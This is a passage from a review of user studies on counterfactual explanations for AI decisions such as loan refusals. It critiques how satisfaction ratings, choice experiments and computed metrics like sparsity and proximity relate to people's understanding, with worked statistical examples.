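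*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), a companion study, used the same three conditions to teach two chess tactics to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online job platform. For example, a placebic explanation was that a move was the most advantageous, while an actionable one was that it attacked the king and rook at once. The workers practised on up to 10 puzzles and then took a test of 5. The chess score was higher for people who took less time and used fewer moves.

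| | No explanation | Placebic | Actionable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Security: average test error in years (lower is better) | 2.87 | 3.05 | 2.52 |
| Chess: average test score (higher is better) | 0.110 | 0.102 | 0.129 |

In both studies, people given actionable explanations did significantly better on the test than people given placebic ones, but the two groups were about equally satisfied with the AI agent. The evidence for equal satisfaction is stronger in the Social Security study, where a statistical test showed that any difference was probably under half a point on a seven-point scale. The chess study found no significant differences in satisfaction among 96 people, but it didn't test for equivalence and may have been too small to detect any.

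The chess result on learning is also less reliable. The researchers discarded 163 of the 371 test attempts, including unfinished ones and those with more than 10 mistakes. This may have removed careless players, but it also removed people who had learned nothing.

The choice of items probably contributed to the result on satisfaction. In the Social Security study, two of the three items about the agent measured whether people enjoyed it, which they could do without learning anything from it. The actionable group scored 0.3 standard deviations higher on items about whether the explanations had helped. This difference wasn't significant, but with 63 people per group, the study was likely to detect only differences of about 0.5 standard deviations or more.

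Some ratings did track performance. People who were more satisfied with the practice section made smaller errors on the test (a correlation of −0.39). But they gave these ratings after the test and had seen their errors as they went along, so they may have been judging their own results.

Neither study used counterfactual explanations, and the researchers wrote all the explanations by hand. But the same mismatch appeared with counterfactuals in the alien game, where the players who learned more didn't rate their explanations any higher. A lender that surveyed its applicants could find them content with letters that taught them nothing about the decision.

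### Satisfaction as a goal

One reply is that satisfaction matters in its own right, whether or not it indicates understanding. Shymanski and colleagues themselves list satisfaction and trust among the goals of explanation. A letter that leaves a refused applicant feeling dismissed is worse than one that doesn't, even if she learns equally little from both. Domnich and colleagues cite VanNostrand's finding that people's satisfaction depended heavily on whether an explanation matched their sense of fairness and whether they felt able to act on it.

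This is a good reason to measure satisfaction and felt fairness and to report them under those names, but a weaker reason to choose the explanation that scores highest. An applicant whose file wrongly lists a $25,000 debt may be satisfied with a polite but uninformative letter and never find the mistake.

Fairness ratings carry a similar risk. Suppose a lender's model uses gender, and a counterfactual shows a rejected applicant that she would have got the loan if she were a man. By CounterEval's wording, this explanation should get a low fairness rating because it operates on a sensitive feature. Yet it may be the most useful explanation for her, since it gives her grounds to contest the decision. A method tuned to raise fairness ratings would leave such explanations out. Researchers would avoid this by asking users separately whether the decision was fair and whether the explanation described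 it truthfully.

### Choosing items, scenarios and checks

Feasibility, overall satisfaction and trust are worth keeping in a study of counterfactuals like A, B and C, but the trust items should refer to the model, as in "I believe this lender would approve me if I made these changes". Using two or three items for each quality would let researchers check their consistency. CounterEval's "understandability" item is useful mainly for finding people who struggled with the language, so a few comprehension questions should replace it as a measure of understanding. The analysis should treat complexity as a distance from the ideal. Borrowed items also need checking. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, point out that researchers often take trust questionnaires from other fields without validating them for AI.

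Each person in CounterEval rated 30 scenarios, which is too many. The survey took 42 minutes on average, or about 10 seconds per rating including reading time, and Domnich and colleagues recommend giving each person a smaller set in future. If each of the 196 people had rated 10 scenarios, the survey would have taken about 14 minutes and each scenario would still have had about 65 ratings. With a typical spread of 1.5 points between raters, the standard error of a scenario's average would be 0.19, compared with 0.11 for the full design. Alternatively, each person could rate 10 scenarios from a pool of 90, giving about 22 ratings per scenario. The standard error would rise to 0.32, but the conclusions would be based on 90 explanations instead of 30. This is probably the better use of raters' time if the aim is to learn what makes counterfactuals satisfying in general.

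Attention checks should catch careless participants without excluding people for unusual opinions. Hidden instructions ("select 2 for this item"), minimum completion times and searches for repetitive answers all do this reasonably well. CounterEval used such checks but also flagged people for their opinions, such as rating a change in place of birth as feasible. Six of the 10 people it excluded had passed the hidden attention check. With so few exclusions, the effect on the results is probably small, but excluding people for their opinions can make participants seem to agree more than they do. It is safer to set the exclusion rules before collecting data and to report results with and without the excluded people.

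## Choice studies: finding which explanation people would act on

In choice studies, people see two or more explanations of the same decision and say which they prefer or would act on. Their choices can reveal preferences that ratings miss, since a refused applicant might give counterfactuals A and B the same feasibility rating and still know which one she would rather follow.

### What a choice adds to a rating

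People use rating scales differently. If a generous applicant gives A a 5 and B a 6, and a strict one gives A a 2 and B a 3, their ratings look far apart although both prefer B. Asking them to choose between A and B removes this difference. It also forces a trade-off, because they can't answer that one large raise and three modest improvements are both "quite feasible". In *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation*, De Toni, Viappiani and colleagues (2022) prefer to learn from judgments like "I prefer option A to option B" because people can rarely express their preferences as numbers.

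Someone who picks B may still think both options are hopeless, so a study should let people answer "neither". A single choice also doesn't show how much better B is, or whether B would beat a different alternative.

In *Evaluating the Practicality of Counterfactual Explanations* (2022), Spreitzer, Haned and van der Linden compared the search method of Wachter and colleagues with CARE, a newer method that also looks for realistic combinations of values and can obey limits, such as never lowering a person's age. The 135 respondents read about "Charlie", who a model predicted would either earn less than $50,000 or fail a school course. They rated each method's explanations on six questions, including whether Charlie could realistically act on them, and then chose the method they preferred.

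CARE won by 113 votes to 22. It also had better ratings overall, but among the 69 people who saw income predictions, the ratings differed significantly on only two of the six questions, both about the number and variety of suggestions. Yet at least 47 of those 69 people must have chosen CARE, since at most 66 of its votes came from people who saw the school predictions. The choice therefore showed a clear preference that was not evident in most of the ratings.

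It is less clear why respondents preferred CARE. They saw five suggestions from CARE and one from the older method, and they always saw CARE first. The older method also often changed only Charlie's age, and in the school example it made Charlie younger. A ban on lowering ages would have prevented this without CARE's other features. A fairer test would give both methods the same limits and the same number of suggestions, and show them in random order.

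### A convincing explanation or an easy plan?

Researchers call a way to reverse an unfavourable decision "recourse". Methods for generating recourse usually minimize the number or size of the changes, assuming that people will then accept and follow the advice. In *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse* (2024), Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima used ratings to test this assumption.

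The participants were 362 employed people in Japan who were interested in a car loan. They described themselves using 16 features, such as education, job position and working hours, and imagined borrowing a third of their annual income. Two weeks later, everyone received a refusal and five "ideal profiles" from a pool of 4,057, each belonging to someone with a sufficiently higher income. One was among the sparsest, one was among the closest, and three were random. Participants rated each profile on a seven-point scale for whether it was a reasonable explanation of the refusal and whether they would act on it.

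Ratings for reasonableness had no significant relationship with either sparsity or proximity. Willingness to act was highest for the smallest changes, fell as the changes grew, and then levelled off. The comments suggest that the two questions gave different results because a small change is easy to make but can seem too trivial to explain a refusal. One participant, whose ideal profile had two to four hours of teleworking a day instead of up to two, wrote "Almost same" and gave the lowest possible rating for reasonableness. Another, who would have had to change ten features, including rising from employee to company president, gave the highest.

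Participants had good reason to doubt the small changes. The fictional lender refused every loan above a quarter of the applicant's income, so teleworking more would have made no difference. Tominaga and colleagues left income out of the profiles because every suggestion would otherwise have included it. The explanations were therefore not valid counterfactuals for the lender's rule, and the result on reasonableness may not apply to explanations like A, B and C. The result on willingness to act is more informative, because the researchers asked participants whether they would carry out the plan to get the loan. It supports sparsity and proximity as measures for small changes, but gives little reason to prefer a plan with eight changes to one with ten.

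### Testing proximity with choices

*Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* cites only the first of these results, that acceptance is unrelated to sparsity and proximity. In its own experiments, people chose between explanations. The researchers invented a lender that considers income, credit score, employment, education and loan amount. They trained a decision tree on the lender's decisions and found counterfactuals by tracing paths from each refusal to nearby approvals.

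In a pilot, 20 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk each saw 20 refusals, each with two counterfactuals, and chose the more acceptable counterfactual. In every pair, one was closer by ordinary range-scaled L1 distance and the other by a distance weighted by the researchers' guesses about how hard each feature is to change. People chose the one with the shorter ordinary distance about 64% of the time, and the sparser one about 69% of the time.

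The researchers conclude that sparsity and proximity don't capture people's preferences well enough. But they tested only pairs on which the two distances disagreed, which left out every pair in which one option was closer on both. If half of all pairs were of this easier kind, and people chose the closer option in 90% of them, proximity would match 77% of choices overall. The 64% covers only the pairs on which the distances disagreed, where people chose the option favored by ordinary distance nearly twice as often as the other.

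The researchers' weights probably did badly because people disagreed about which features are hard to change. One participant ranked credit score as the second-easiest of the five features to change and another ranked it as the hardest, so no single set of weights could suit both.

### Estimating personal weights

For the main study, the researchers interviewed 41 people by video in two sessions of about an hour each. They recruited participants through student mailing lists, personal contacts and social media. In the first session, participants imagined 25 loan refusals and chose which of two counterfactuals they would be more willing to act on. The researchers used these choices to estimate how hard each person found it to change each feature.

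They did this with the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians also use to rank sports teams from match results. It gives every feature i a strength βᵢ, which is higher if the person is more willing to change that feature. The probability that she would rather change feature i than feature j is

P(i over j) = exp(βᵢ) / (exp(βᵢ) + exp(βⱼ))

Suppose an applicant would rather reduce her debt than raise her income in three choices out of four. The odds are 3 to 1, so the two strengths differ by ln 3, or 1.10. Suppose she would also rather improve her credit score than reduce her debt in two choices out of three, or odds of 2 to 1. The model then predicts odds of 6 to 1, a probability of 86%, that she would rather improve her credit score than raise her income, even if she never compared the two.

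The researchers take the negative of each strength as the feature's weight, wᵢ = −βᵢ, and use it to calculate a personal cost:

cost = Σ wᵢ · |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| / rᵢ

This is L1 distance with each term multiplied by how hard the person finds that change.

The result of this calculation can depend on where researchers set the zero point for the strengths. Choices between features determine only the differences between strengths, so adding the same number to all of them leaves every predicted probability unchanged, but it can change which explanation has the lower cost. With weights of 1 for income, 1 for debt and 4 for credit score, A has a cost of 0.40 and B has a cost of 0.73. Adding 6 to each weight gives 7, 7 and 10, and B then has the lower cost (2.73 against 2.80). Researchers using this method should therefore report their zero point. Fitting the weights directly to the sizes of the changes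 in each option would avoid the problem.

Twenty-five choices is also a small number for comparing five features, which make ten pairs. Even if each choice compared only two features, each pair would be compared only two or three times.

Despite this, the personal weights predicted new choices well. In the second session, each participant saw 15 new refusals, each with one option that had a shorter ordinary distance and another with a lower personal cost. On average, participants chose the option with the lower cost 80.2% of the time. Of the 41 participants, 31 did so in at least 70% of cases, and only two in fewer than half. In the first session, which compared ordinary distance with a single set of weights based on the pilot, most participants had chosen the option those weights favoured only 40–60% of the time. The second-session result is the best evidence in the study because it tests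 the personal weights on choices that weren't used to estimate them.

The researchers again chose pairs on which the two measures disagreed, so each choice could agree with only one of them. Ordinary distance agreed with 64% of choices when compared with the pilot's weights and about 20% when compared with personal weights, partly because personal weights matched people's choices better than the pilot's had. The 20% figure therefore doesn't measure how often ordinary distance agrees with people across all pairs.

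### Finding the limits

Some pilot participants had chosen an option only because the alternative asked for an implausibly large change, so the researchers used nine refusals in the second session to look for limits on the changes participants would choose. Suppose a participant preferred raising her monthly income from $5,000 to $5,500 over borrowing $9,000 instead of $10,000. The interviewer would raise the proposed income to $6,000, then $6,500 and so on, while keeping the loan option the same. At each step, she could keep her choice, switch to the smaller loan or reject both. If she switched, the interviewer would then reduce the loan in the same way.

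Participants often gave practical reasons for stopping. One would not accept a credit score target above 780 because reaching it would take years of on-time payments. Another said they couldn't realistically raise their income by more than 20% without changing jobs.

A switch is weaker evidence of a limit than a rejection of both options. Someone who switches to the smaller loan may still find the raise acceptable, but now think it is the harder option. To rule this out, the researchers asked participants for their reasons. The starting point and step size may also have affected the answers, since a request for $8,000 can seem more reasonable after one for $7,500 than on its own.

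Participants also judged another ten refusals, which were used to test whether people prefer round numbers, such as an income of $5,500 instead of $5,257.29. They chose the round version 50.6% of the time, so there was no sign of an overall preference. Rounding also made the change larger or smaller, and participants said they cared more about this than about how the number looked. For counterfactual A, this suggests that many applicants would rather hear the exact threshold of $58,750 than the rounder $60,000, because it requires a smaller change.

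### A two-stage model of choice

The researchers combine the limits and weights in the Acceptability and Weighted Proximity model, which predicts choices in two stages:

1. Discard every explanation that exceeds any of the person's limits.
2. Choose the remaining explanation with the lowest personal cost.

Consider three applicants with the same file. The first finds it hard to raise her income, the second finds it hard to improve his credit score, and the third agrees with the second but won't accept an income rise above 30%. The weights are for income, debt and credit score, in that order:

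| Applicant | Weights | Cost of A | Cost of B | Cost of C | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3, 1, 1 | 1.20 | 0.53 | 1.50 | B |
| Second | 1, 1, 4 | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.70 | A |
| Third | 1, 1, 4, with an income limit | Discarded | 0.73 | Discarded | B |

The third applicant rejects A and C outright because both raise income by 50%, from 40 to 60. B needs a rise of only 12.5%. He chooses B, even though it ranks worst under his weights, because it is the only one he considers possible.

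No set of positive weights can give C a smaller weighted change than A, since C requires the same income and a lower debt. The model has no term for C's larger safety margin, which some applicants would want.

The researchers report that the model predicts people's choices with 84.4% accuracy. This estimate is imprecise because it comes from only 32 cases, of which the model got 27 right. Even if the cases were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 68% to 93%.

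The interviewer looked for limits in 369 cases (41 people with nine refusals each). In the 32 cases, participants eventually switched to the other option, which showed that both had been acceptable. In the other 337, participants rejected both options, either immediately or after the interviewer had raised the change. This is good evidence that limits matter, but it also means the accuracy figure measures only the second stage. Unlike with the weights, the researchers did not use limits from one session to predict rejections in another.

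The model's structure also came from the data used to test it, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have inflated the result. They also say the model improves on measures such as proximity by 34%, but this appears to compare its 84% with about 63% in the pilot, which involved different people and different pairs. The 80.2% is a sounder figure to quote because it is based on 615 choices.

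All the loans were imaginary, so participants lost nothing by rejecting both options. A real applicant who needs a car might accept a suggestion, such as getting a raise or a second job, that she would dismiss in a study interview. People may also overestimate what they would do, since it takes no effort to say you would improve your credit score.

### Personalised recourse

A lender could use choices like these to tailor its advice. De Toni and colleagues designed PEAR, a system that does this interactively. It shows a person a few plans, asks her to choose one, updates its estimate of how much effort different changes would take her, and selects the next set of plans to be as informative as possible. In tests on synthetic and real-world datasets, its plans required up to 50% less effort than those of methods that ignore the user's preferences.

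In PEAR, one change can also affect how hard another is. A new degree may make a raise easier to get, so the same two steps can take less effort in one order than in the other, which a counterfactual alone doesn't show.

Lenders can also ask about limits directly. Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, suggest that applicants first mark the features they can't change and then rank the others by difficulty. The team distinguishes hard constraints, which rule out a feature completely, from soft ones, which only make it more costly to change. They simulated applicants with different hard constraints on a loan dataset in which people can normally change four features: income, savings, loan duration and loan amount. An exact search considered only plausible results, while a faster method, based on neural networks, treated plausibility as desirable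 but not essential:

| Features the applicant can change | Exact search: valid | Faster method: valid | Faster method: plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95.9% | 99.9% | 88.6% |
| 3 | 79.6% | 99.5% | 68.9% |
| 2 | 53.9% | 99.1% | 48.1% |
| 1 | 22.0% | 83.6% | 25.8% |

When applicants could change only two features, nearly half had no plausible route to approval. The faster method still found an answer for almost everyone, but fewer than half of its answers were plausible. The average cost of the exact search's plans rose only from 0.057 to 0.078, but that average covers only successful plans, so an evaluation of personalised explanations should also report how many people receive one.

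The fictional lender in the loan example is unusually generous in this respect, since a change to any one feature can be enough.

Budde and colleagues had no data on real people's preferences, so the percentages show what could happen under certain constraints but not how many applicants have them.

### When the preferred explanation works less well

Even a personalised counterfactual depends on what the lender knows about the person's circumstances. Suppose the refused applicant's employer has frozen pay. Showing her A, B and C together wouldn't help, since all three require a higher income. A ranked list of the features that matter might help more, because she could see that her debt counts too. She could then work on that instead, although the list wouldn't tell her how much she must repay.

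In *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (2025), Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos had participants play college career counsellors helping students reapply for internships after a refusal. Each student had zero to five stars in each of four skills, and each course added one star. Participants could choose up to four courses over three semesters, and they earned a larger bonus if the new application succeeded sooner.

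In the first experiment, participants saw either a counterfactual, which gave star ratings that would have led to acceptance, or a ranked list of the three most important skills. The model's inputs did not include the course timetable. Students could follow the counterfactual in two semesters if the timetable was convenient, but needed three if it was awkward, even though a different set of courses would have worked in two.

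Applications succeeded about as often with the counterfactual (78.5%) as with the list (77.2%). But with the awkward timetable, successful plans took an average of 2.90 semesters with the counterfactual and 2.47 with the list. Every successful plan took two or three semesters, so roughly 90% of the counterfactual plans took three, compared with 47% of the list plans. Most participants copied the counterfactual. With the convenient timetable, copying it produced slightly shorter plans than using the list (2.00 semesters against 2.08).

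Two more experiments compared the list with other explanations:

| Explanation compared with the list | Applications accepted | Semesters, awkward timetable | Share who preferred it to the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| One counterfactual | 78.5% vs 77.2% | 2.90 vs 2.47 | 74% |
| Bar chart of each skill's importance | 81.0% vs 79.2% | 2.62 vs 2.52 | 76% |
| Two counterfactuals | 88.1% vs 72.3% | 2.95 vs 2.36 | 75% |

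Showing two counterfactuals significantly increased acceptance, and it also led to faster plans when one suited the timetable. When neither did, participants mostly followed one anyway.

In all three experiments, about three-quarters of participants preferred the counterfactuals to the list, although the list led to faster plans under the awkward timetable. This mismatch may arise partly because Upadhyay and colleagues had participants choose between the formats after seeing a refused application without the timetable that made the counterfactuals less useful. Many said they liked the exact numbers, which are an advantage when the applicant can follow the suggested route.

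The researchers designed the awkward timetable so that following the counterfactual would be slow, so the experiments show that counterfactuals can lead people to worse plans, but not that they usually do. The participants were also advising fictional students, and someone planning her own life might look harder for a quicker route. The average number of semesters also excludes failed applications. In the third experiment, the list produced faster successes but fewer of them, so which explanation is better depends on how much a semester's delay matters compared with another refusal.

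### Willingness to act is not understanding

None of these choices or plans directly shows whether someone understands the model. An applicant might choose B because a $5,000 raise sounds manageable, without knowing how the lender weighs income against debt. If she made the changes to her income and debt but couldn't raise her credit score, the lender would still refuse her, at p = 0.35. To test her understanding, a study could ask her to predict that decision instead of asking whether she prefers B.

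The reverse can also happen. In the experiment by Spreitzer and colleagues, the older method produced a counterfactual in which Charlie was younger. This was useless as advice, but it showed that the model's prediction depended on age.

Researchers can measure both qualities in one study by asking people to choose an explanation and then predict the model's decisions on a few new cases. They should also ask applicants who choose explanation B about partly completed plans, since people often do only some of what they intend. The lender would have to check applicants' files when they reapply to find out whether they acted on their choice.

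## Do the computed metrics agree with people?

Researchers who report only computed metrics assume that better scores mean better explanations for people. Dembinsky and colleagues list 25 papers with metrics for "minimality", such as sparsity and proximity. They give the usual reason for these metrics, which is that small changes keep counterfactuals "understandable and believable". Testing that claim requires evidence from people who read the explanations.

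### What a metric should and should not track

A computed metric needs the same checks as a new psychological test. It should correlate with other measures of the same quality, which psychologists call convergent evidence. Kareem and colleagues found that two plausibility scores did not correlate in this way. If the number of changed features measures how easy an explanation is to understand, people should score higher on comprehension tests when fewer features change.

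A metric should also not correlate with things unrelated to the quality it is meant to measure (discriminant evidence). For example, the distance to a counterfactual depends partly on how far the applicant was from approval. A clarity score based on distance would therefore be lower for letters to the applicants furthest from approval, however clear those letters were.

Finally, the relationship should hold for new explanations, new datasets and new methods, because those are what people will use the metric to judge.

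A correlation is easier to judge when expressed as a choice. Suppose someone picks two explanations at random and uses a metric to guess which one people rated higher. If the scores and ratings follow a normal distribution, the guess is right with probability

1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

This gives 60% for a correlation of 0.3, 67% for 0.5 and 86% for 0.9. A correlation of 0.3 can be statistically significant and still be little better than chance.

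### Seven metrics and five ratings

*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* compares standard metrics with people's ratings of the same explanations. The researchers generated 85 counterfactuals, 25 or 30 from each of three datasets on mushrooms, heart disease and obesity. They recruited 167 people online, who rated 12 explanations each, so every explanation had about 24 raters. Participants rated whether the model's prediction was accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. The researchers also averaged these five ratings into a combined score.

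They then computed seven metrics for each counterfactual. Five were versions of scores from earlier sections: sparsity, proximity, closeness to the training data, the trust score and an oracle score. A sixth, diversity, measures how unrelated the changed features are to one another.

The seventh, completeness, measures how much of the model's reasoning the changed features cover. It is the total importance of the changed features divided by the total importance of the model's top features. Suppose the average loan applicant has an income of 50, a debt of 20 and a credit score of 650. Each feature's importance in the refusal is then the size of its term in the lender's formula, which is 0.8 for income, 0.5 for debt and 0.2 for credit score. Counterfactual A changes only income, so its completeness is 0.8/1.5, or 53%. C scores 87% and B scores 100%. This is the reverse of the sparsity ranking,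 which puts A first and B last, so the two metrics can't both agree with people's judgments of these three.

The main correlations with the ratings were:

| Data | Metrics | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All 85 explanations | Trust score | 0.31 with the combined score |
| All 85 explanations | The other six | Between −0.1 and 0.1 |
| Mushrooms | Sparsity, proximity, closeness, diversity | −0.38 to −0.64 with detail, satisfaction and the combined score |
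| Obesity | Diversity, trust score, completeness | 0.37 to 0.52 with several ratings, including satisfaction |
| Heart disease | All seven | None significant |

The five ratings were closely correlated (Cronbach's alpha = 0.88), as if people had mostly reported one overall impression. This is a problem for the combined score because one of the five questions is about the model's prediction rather than the explanation, and there is no reason to expect a good metric of explanation quality to correlate with the answers to that question.

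### Which end of the scale is good?

The direction of these correlations is uncertain. Participants answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely yes") to 4 ("definitely not"), so lower numbers are better ratings. The researchers interpret the correlations as if higher numbers were better. That would be correct if they had reversed the answers first, but their description of the averaging doesn't mention this.

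The published averages in the newer study are almost certainly unreversed, meaning that 1 is the best score, judging by an earlier survey from the same group. In *An Empirical Investigation of Users’ Assessment of XAI Explanations*, Liedeker, Düsing and colleagues asked 280 people the same five questions on the same scale, about a model that assessed credit risk. About 75% found the counterfactual explanations understandable, but only about 40% found them detailed enough. In the newer study, the average was 1.87 for understandability and between 2.12 and 2.20 for the other ratings. If 1 is the best score, understandability again comes out best. If the researchers had reversed the answers, it would come out worst, and most people would have found the explanations hard to understand.

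The correlations could still be based on reversed answers. The two possibilities lead to opposite conclusions:

| Result | If the researchers reversed the answers | If they did not |
|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms: negative for sparsity, proximity, closeness and diversity | People preferred fewer and smaller changes | People preferred more and larger changes |
| Obesity: positive for diversity, trust score and completeness | People preferred explanations that covered more of the important features | People preferred explanations that covered fewer |
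| All data: positive for the trust score | People preferred counterfactuals typical of the target class | People preferred untypical ones |

The mushroom result makes more sense without reversal. It would be strange if people found explanations with fewer changes more detailed, and in the earlier survey, the share of people satisfied with the detail rose from about 35% for one feature to 60% for three. The obesity result makes more sense with reversal, since it is hard to see why people would dislike explanations that mention what mattered most to the model. The published results don't settle the question, so the study isn't reliable evidence for or against a preference for sparser counterfactuals unless the researchers clarify how they coded the answers.

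Uncertainty about which end of the scale is good doesn't affect the size of the correlations or the disagreement between datasets. For example, the correlation for diversity has opposite signs in the mushroom and obesity datasets either way.

### What the study could detect

The results for single datasets rest on 25 or 30 explanations. With n explanations, the smallest true correlation that a study has an 80% chance of detecting is about

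r = tanh(2.8 / √(n − 3))

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent and 2.8 combines the usual significance threshold and power, as in the section on comprehension studies. This gives 0.49 for 30 explanations, 0.53 for 25 and 0.30 for all 85. The researchers argue that correlations below 0.30 would be of little practical use, so missing them doesn't matter. That is a fair defence of the pooled results, but the heart disease data could easily hide a correlation of 0.4.

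Noise in the ratings makes correlations harder to find. The correlation that researchers observe is roughly

observed r = true r × √(reliability of the metric × reliability of the ratings)

Unlike sparsity, people's ratings are not perfectly reliable. The reported agreement between individual raters is low, and the averaged ratings are only modestly reliable. If the averages had a reliability of 0.6, a true correlation of 0.50 would be measured as 0.39, and even a metric that matched people's true judgments perfectly would reach only 0.77.

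More raters would help. If one person's rating has reliability ρ, the average of k people has reliability

kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With ρ at 0.06, 24 raters give a reliability of 0.60, and it takes 63 to reach 0.80.

The range of explanations matters too. One method generated all 85 counterfactuals, so their scores probably vary less than those of explanations from many methods. If u is the narrower spread divided by the full spread, a correlation of r over the full range shrinks to

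r·u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Halving the spread lowers a correlation of 0.50 to 0.28. In the loan example, people might disagree about which of A, B and C is best, and no metric could then predict their ratings well. If the counterfactual with an impossible credit score of 1,000 were added, people would agree much more, and almost any plausibility score would look better. The appropriate range depends on the use. Choosing between two good methods requires a metric that works over a narrow range, while filtering out absurd explanations only requires one that works over a wide range.

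These three problems hide real relationships, whereas running many tests produces false ones. Seven metrics, six ratings (counting the combined score) and three datasets make 126 correlations, of which about six would be significant at the 5% level by chance. The mushroom data alone contain a dozen correlations of 0.38 or more in absolute value, but these aren't independent, because the ratings are correlated with each other and counterfactuals with more changes also tend to be further away. A single chance pattern could therefore produce all twelve.

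After a strict correction for 126 tests, a correlation would need to be about 0.61 to be significant with a sample of 30 explanations, or 0.65 with 25. The strongest mushroom result (0.64 in absolute value) is therefore borderline, and the strongest obesity result (0.52) is too weak.

The pooled result for the trust score is statistically stronger, with a p-value of 0.004, which would remain significant after correcting for seven metrics. But pooling lets differences between datasets affect the correlation. The average combined score was 2.06 for mushrooms, 2.09 for obesity and 2.19 for heart disease. If trust scores differed between the datasets in the same pattern, this alone could produce a correlation of about 0.25, even if trust scores were unrelated to which explanation people preferred within each dataset. Subtracting each dataset's averages before pooling would remove this effect.

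### Do several metrics together do better?

Papers often report several metrics side by side, in the hope that together they capture quality. The researchers tested this by trying to predict the ratings from all 127 combinations of the seven metrics, using five kinds of statistical model. They used R² to measure how well each model predicted the ratings of explanations that were not used to fit it. R² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average rating, and negative for worse ones.

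Most R² values were negative. The average was −1.25 for linear regression and −0.47 for random forests, the best of the five models. In the paper's detailed example, satisfaction with the heart disease explanations, random forests averaged 0.07 and reached 0.33 with the best combination of metrics. That top score is partly luck, because it is the best of 127 attempts on the same few explanations.

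A sample this small could produce these poor results even if the metrics were fairly informative. With 30 explanations and five-fold cross-validation, each model is fitted to only 24. Suppose the seven metrics explained 30% of the variation in ratings. A linear regression using all seven would still predict ratings of new explanations slightly worse than guessing the average rating every time (an R² of about −0.03), because errors in estimating the seven coefficients would outweigh the benefit of using the metrics.

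The way R² was calculated may have lowered the figures further. R² is often computed separately for each test group, here five or six explanations, and then averaged. With groups of six, always predicting the average training rating would then score about −0.4. The researchers also found that predictions got worse with more than three or four metrics, which is typical of models with too little data.

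Domnich and colleagues predicted satisfaction much more successfully, but they used people's other ratings of the same explanations, which a computed metric can't replace.

### What survives

The study gives good evidence that none of these metrics could stand in for people's ratings across all domains. For six of the seven, the correlation with ratings over all 85 explanations was below 0.1 in absolute value. With that many explanations, the true correlation is unlikely to be above about 0.3, or 0.4 after allowing for ratings with a reliability of 0.6.

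The evidence that the relationships differ between domains is also fairly good. The correlation between diversity and satisfaction was −0.38 or lower in the mushroom domain and 0.37 or higher in the obesity domain. A gap that large would arise by chance in only about one in 200 studies, although the researchers did not single out this comparison in advance.

A metric may still work well within one domain. If the strongest mushroom correlation is real, the metric would pick the better-rated of two explanations 72% of the time. Proximity also did better than chance in the pilot for *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, where it matched about 64% of choices. But a lender would have to ask some of its applicants to find out whether they respond like people judging mushrooms or people judging obesity.

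Correlations also don't show what would happen if someone deliberately improved a metric. To test that, researchers have to change the property it measures and see whether people respond. In their credit survey, Liedeker and colleagues varied the number of features in each counterfactual. People found counterfactuals with one, two or three features about equally understandable, so improving sparsity within this small range did not make them seem more understandable.

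### Making explanations less correct

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied the quality of explanations in controlled steps and tested people's comprehension instead of asking for ratings. They studied feature attributions, which are importance scores for each part of an input. Researchers often score these attributions for correctness, meaning how accurately they reflect the model's reasoning.

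Baer and colleagues showed 200 people curves that rose and fell at random. Each curve also had one added peak or valley, which determined whether a simulated AI labelled the curve A or B. Because the curves already had many random peaks and valleys, people needed a coloured highlight to find the added one. The researchers varied how much of the correct region the highlight covered (100%, 85%, 70% or 55%) by shifting it sideways, and randomly assigned each person to one of the four levels. Everyone practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the AI's labels for 20 more without feedback.

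| Correctness | People | Accuracy on the test | People who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Accuracy was significantly lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 14.8 percentage points to a gain of 1.7. Between 70% and 55%, Baer and colleagues ruled out a further drop of 10 points or more. They suggest that people can no longer use the explanations below some threshold between 100% and 70%.

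A simpler explanation for the levelling off is that scores had little room left to fall. Guessing gives 50%, and people at 70% correctness were only about four points above that, so another 10-point drop would have put them well below chance. An easier task, on which people at 70% correctness still did well, would test the threshold better.

Even fully correct explanations didn't help everyone. Of the 51 people who saw them, 23 got at least 80% of the labels right, while many of the others scored close to chance. People's ratings didn't reliably show who had learned something. They correlated with accuracy at 0.28 to 0.43 when the explanations were fully correct, and mostly near zero otherwise. At the two lowest levels of correctness, about 40% of people agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although they could barely predict its decisions.

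The percentages don't apply to counterfactual explanations, because a highlight can cover 85% of a region, but a statement such as "The lender would have approved you with an income of $60,000" is either true or false.

A comparable experiment could give people sets of counterfactuals in which some are invalid. This happens in practice when a lender retrains its model after sending letters, or when a language model gives a wrong account of its own decisions. Another version could overstate the required income by different amounts. Baer and colleagues note that counterfactuals would need their own manipulation. Their design applies well to counterfactuals, and so does their finding that a difference in a computed score can be too small, or too low on the scale, to have a detectable effect on people.

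### Scores and comprehension

Recent studies of how well people understand counterfactuals have mostly compared formats and interfaces, rather than explanations that score high and low on a metric. The alien-feeding game is one of the closest things to a test of the metrics, and its results favoured proximity over plausibility in that setting.

*Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) tested interval counterfactuals, which, like VanNostrand's regions, give ranges of values. The usual metrics don't cover this format, because sparsity and proximity score single points. The 236 participants estimated house prices with an AI's help and received intervals, single-point counterfactuals, feature-importance scores or no explanation.

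When participants could see the AI's price and any explanation, the interval group estimated the true prices better than the group without explanations, but the other two groups did not do significantly better than the group without explanations. Participants then predicted the AI's price for new houses without seeing explanations, and no group did significantly better than any other.

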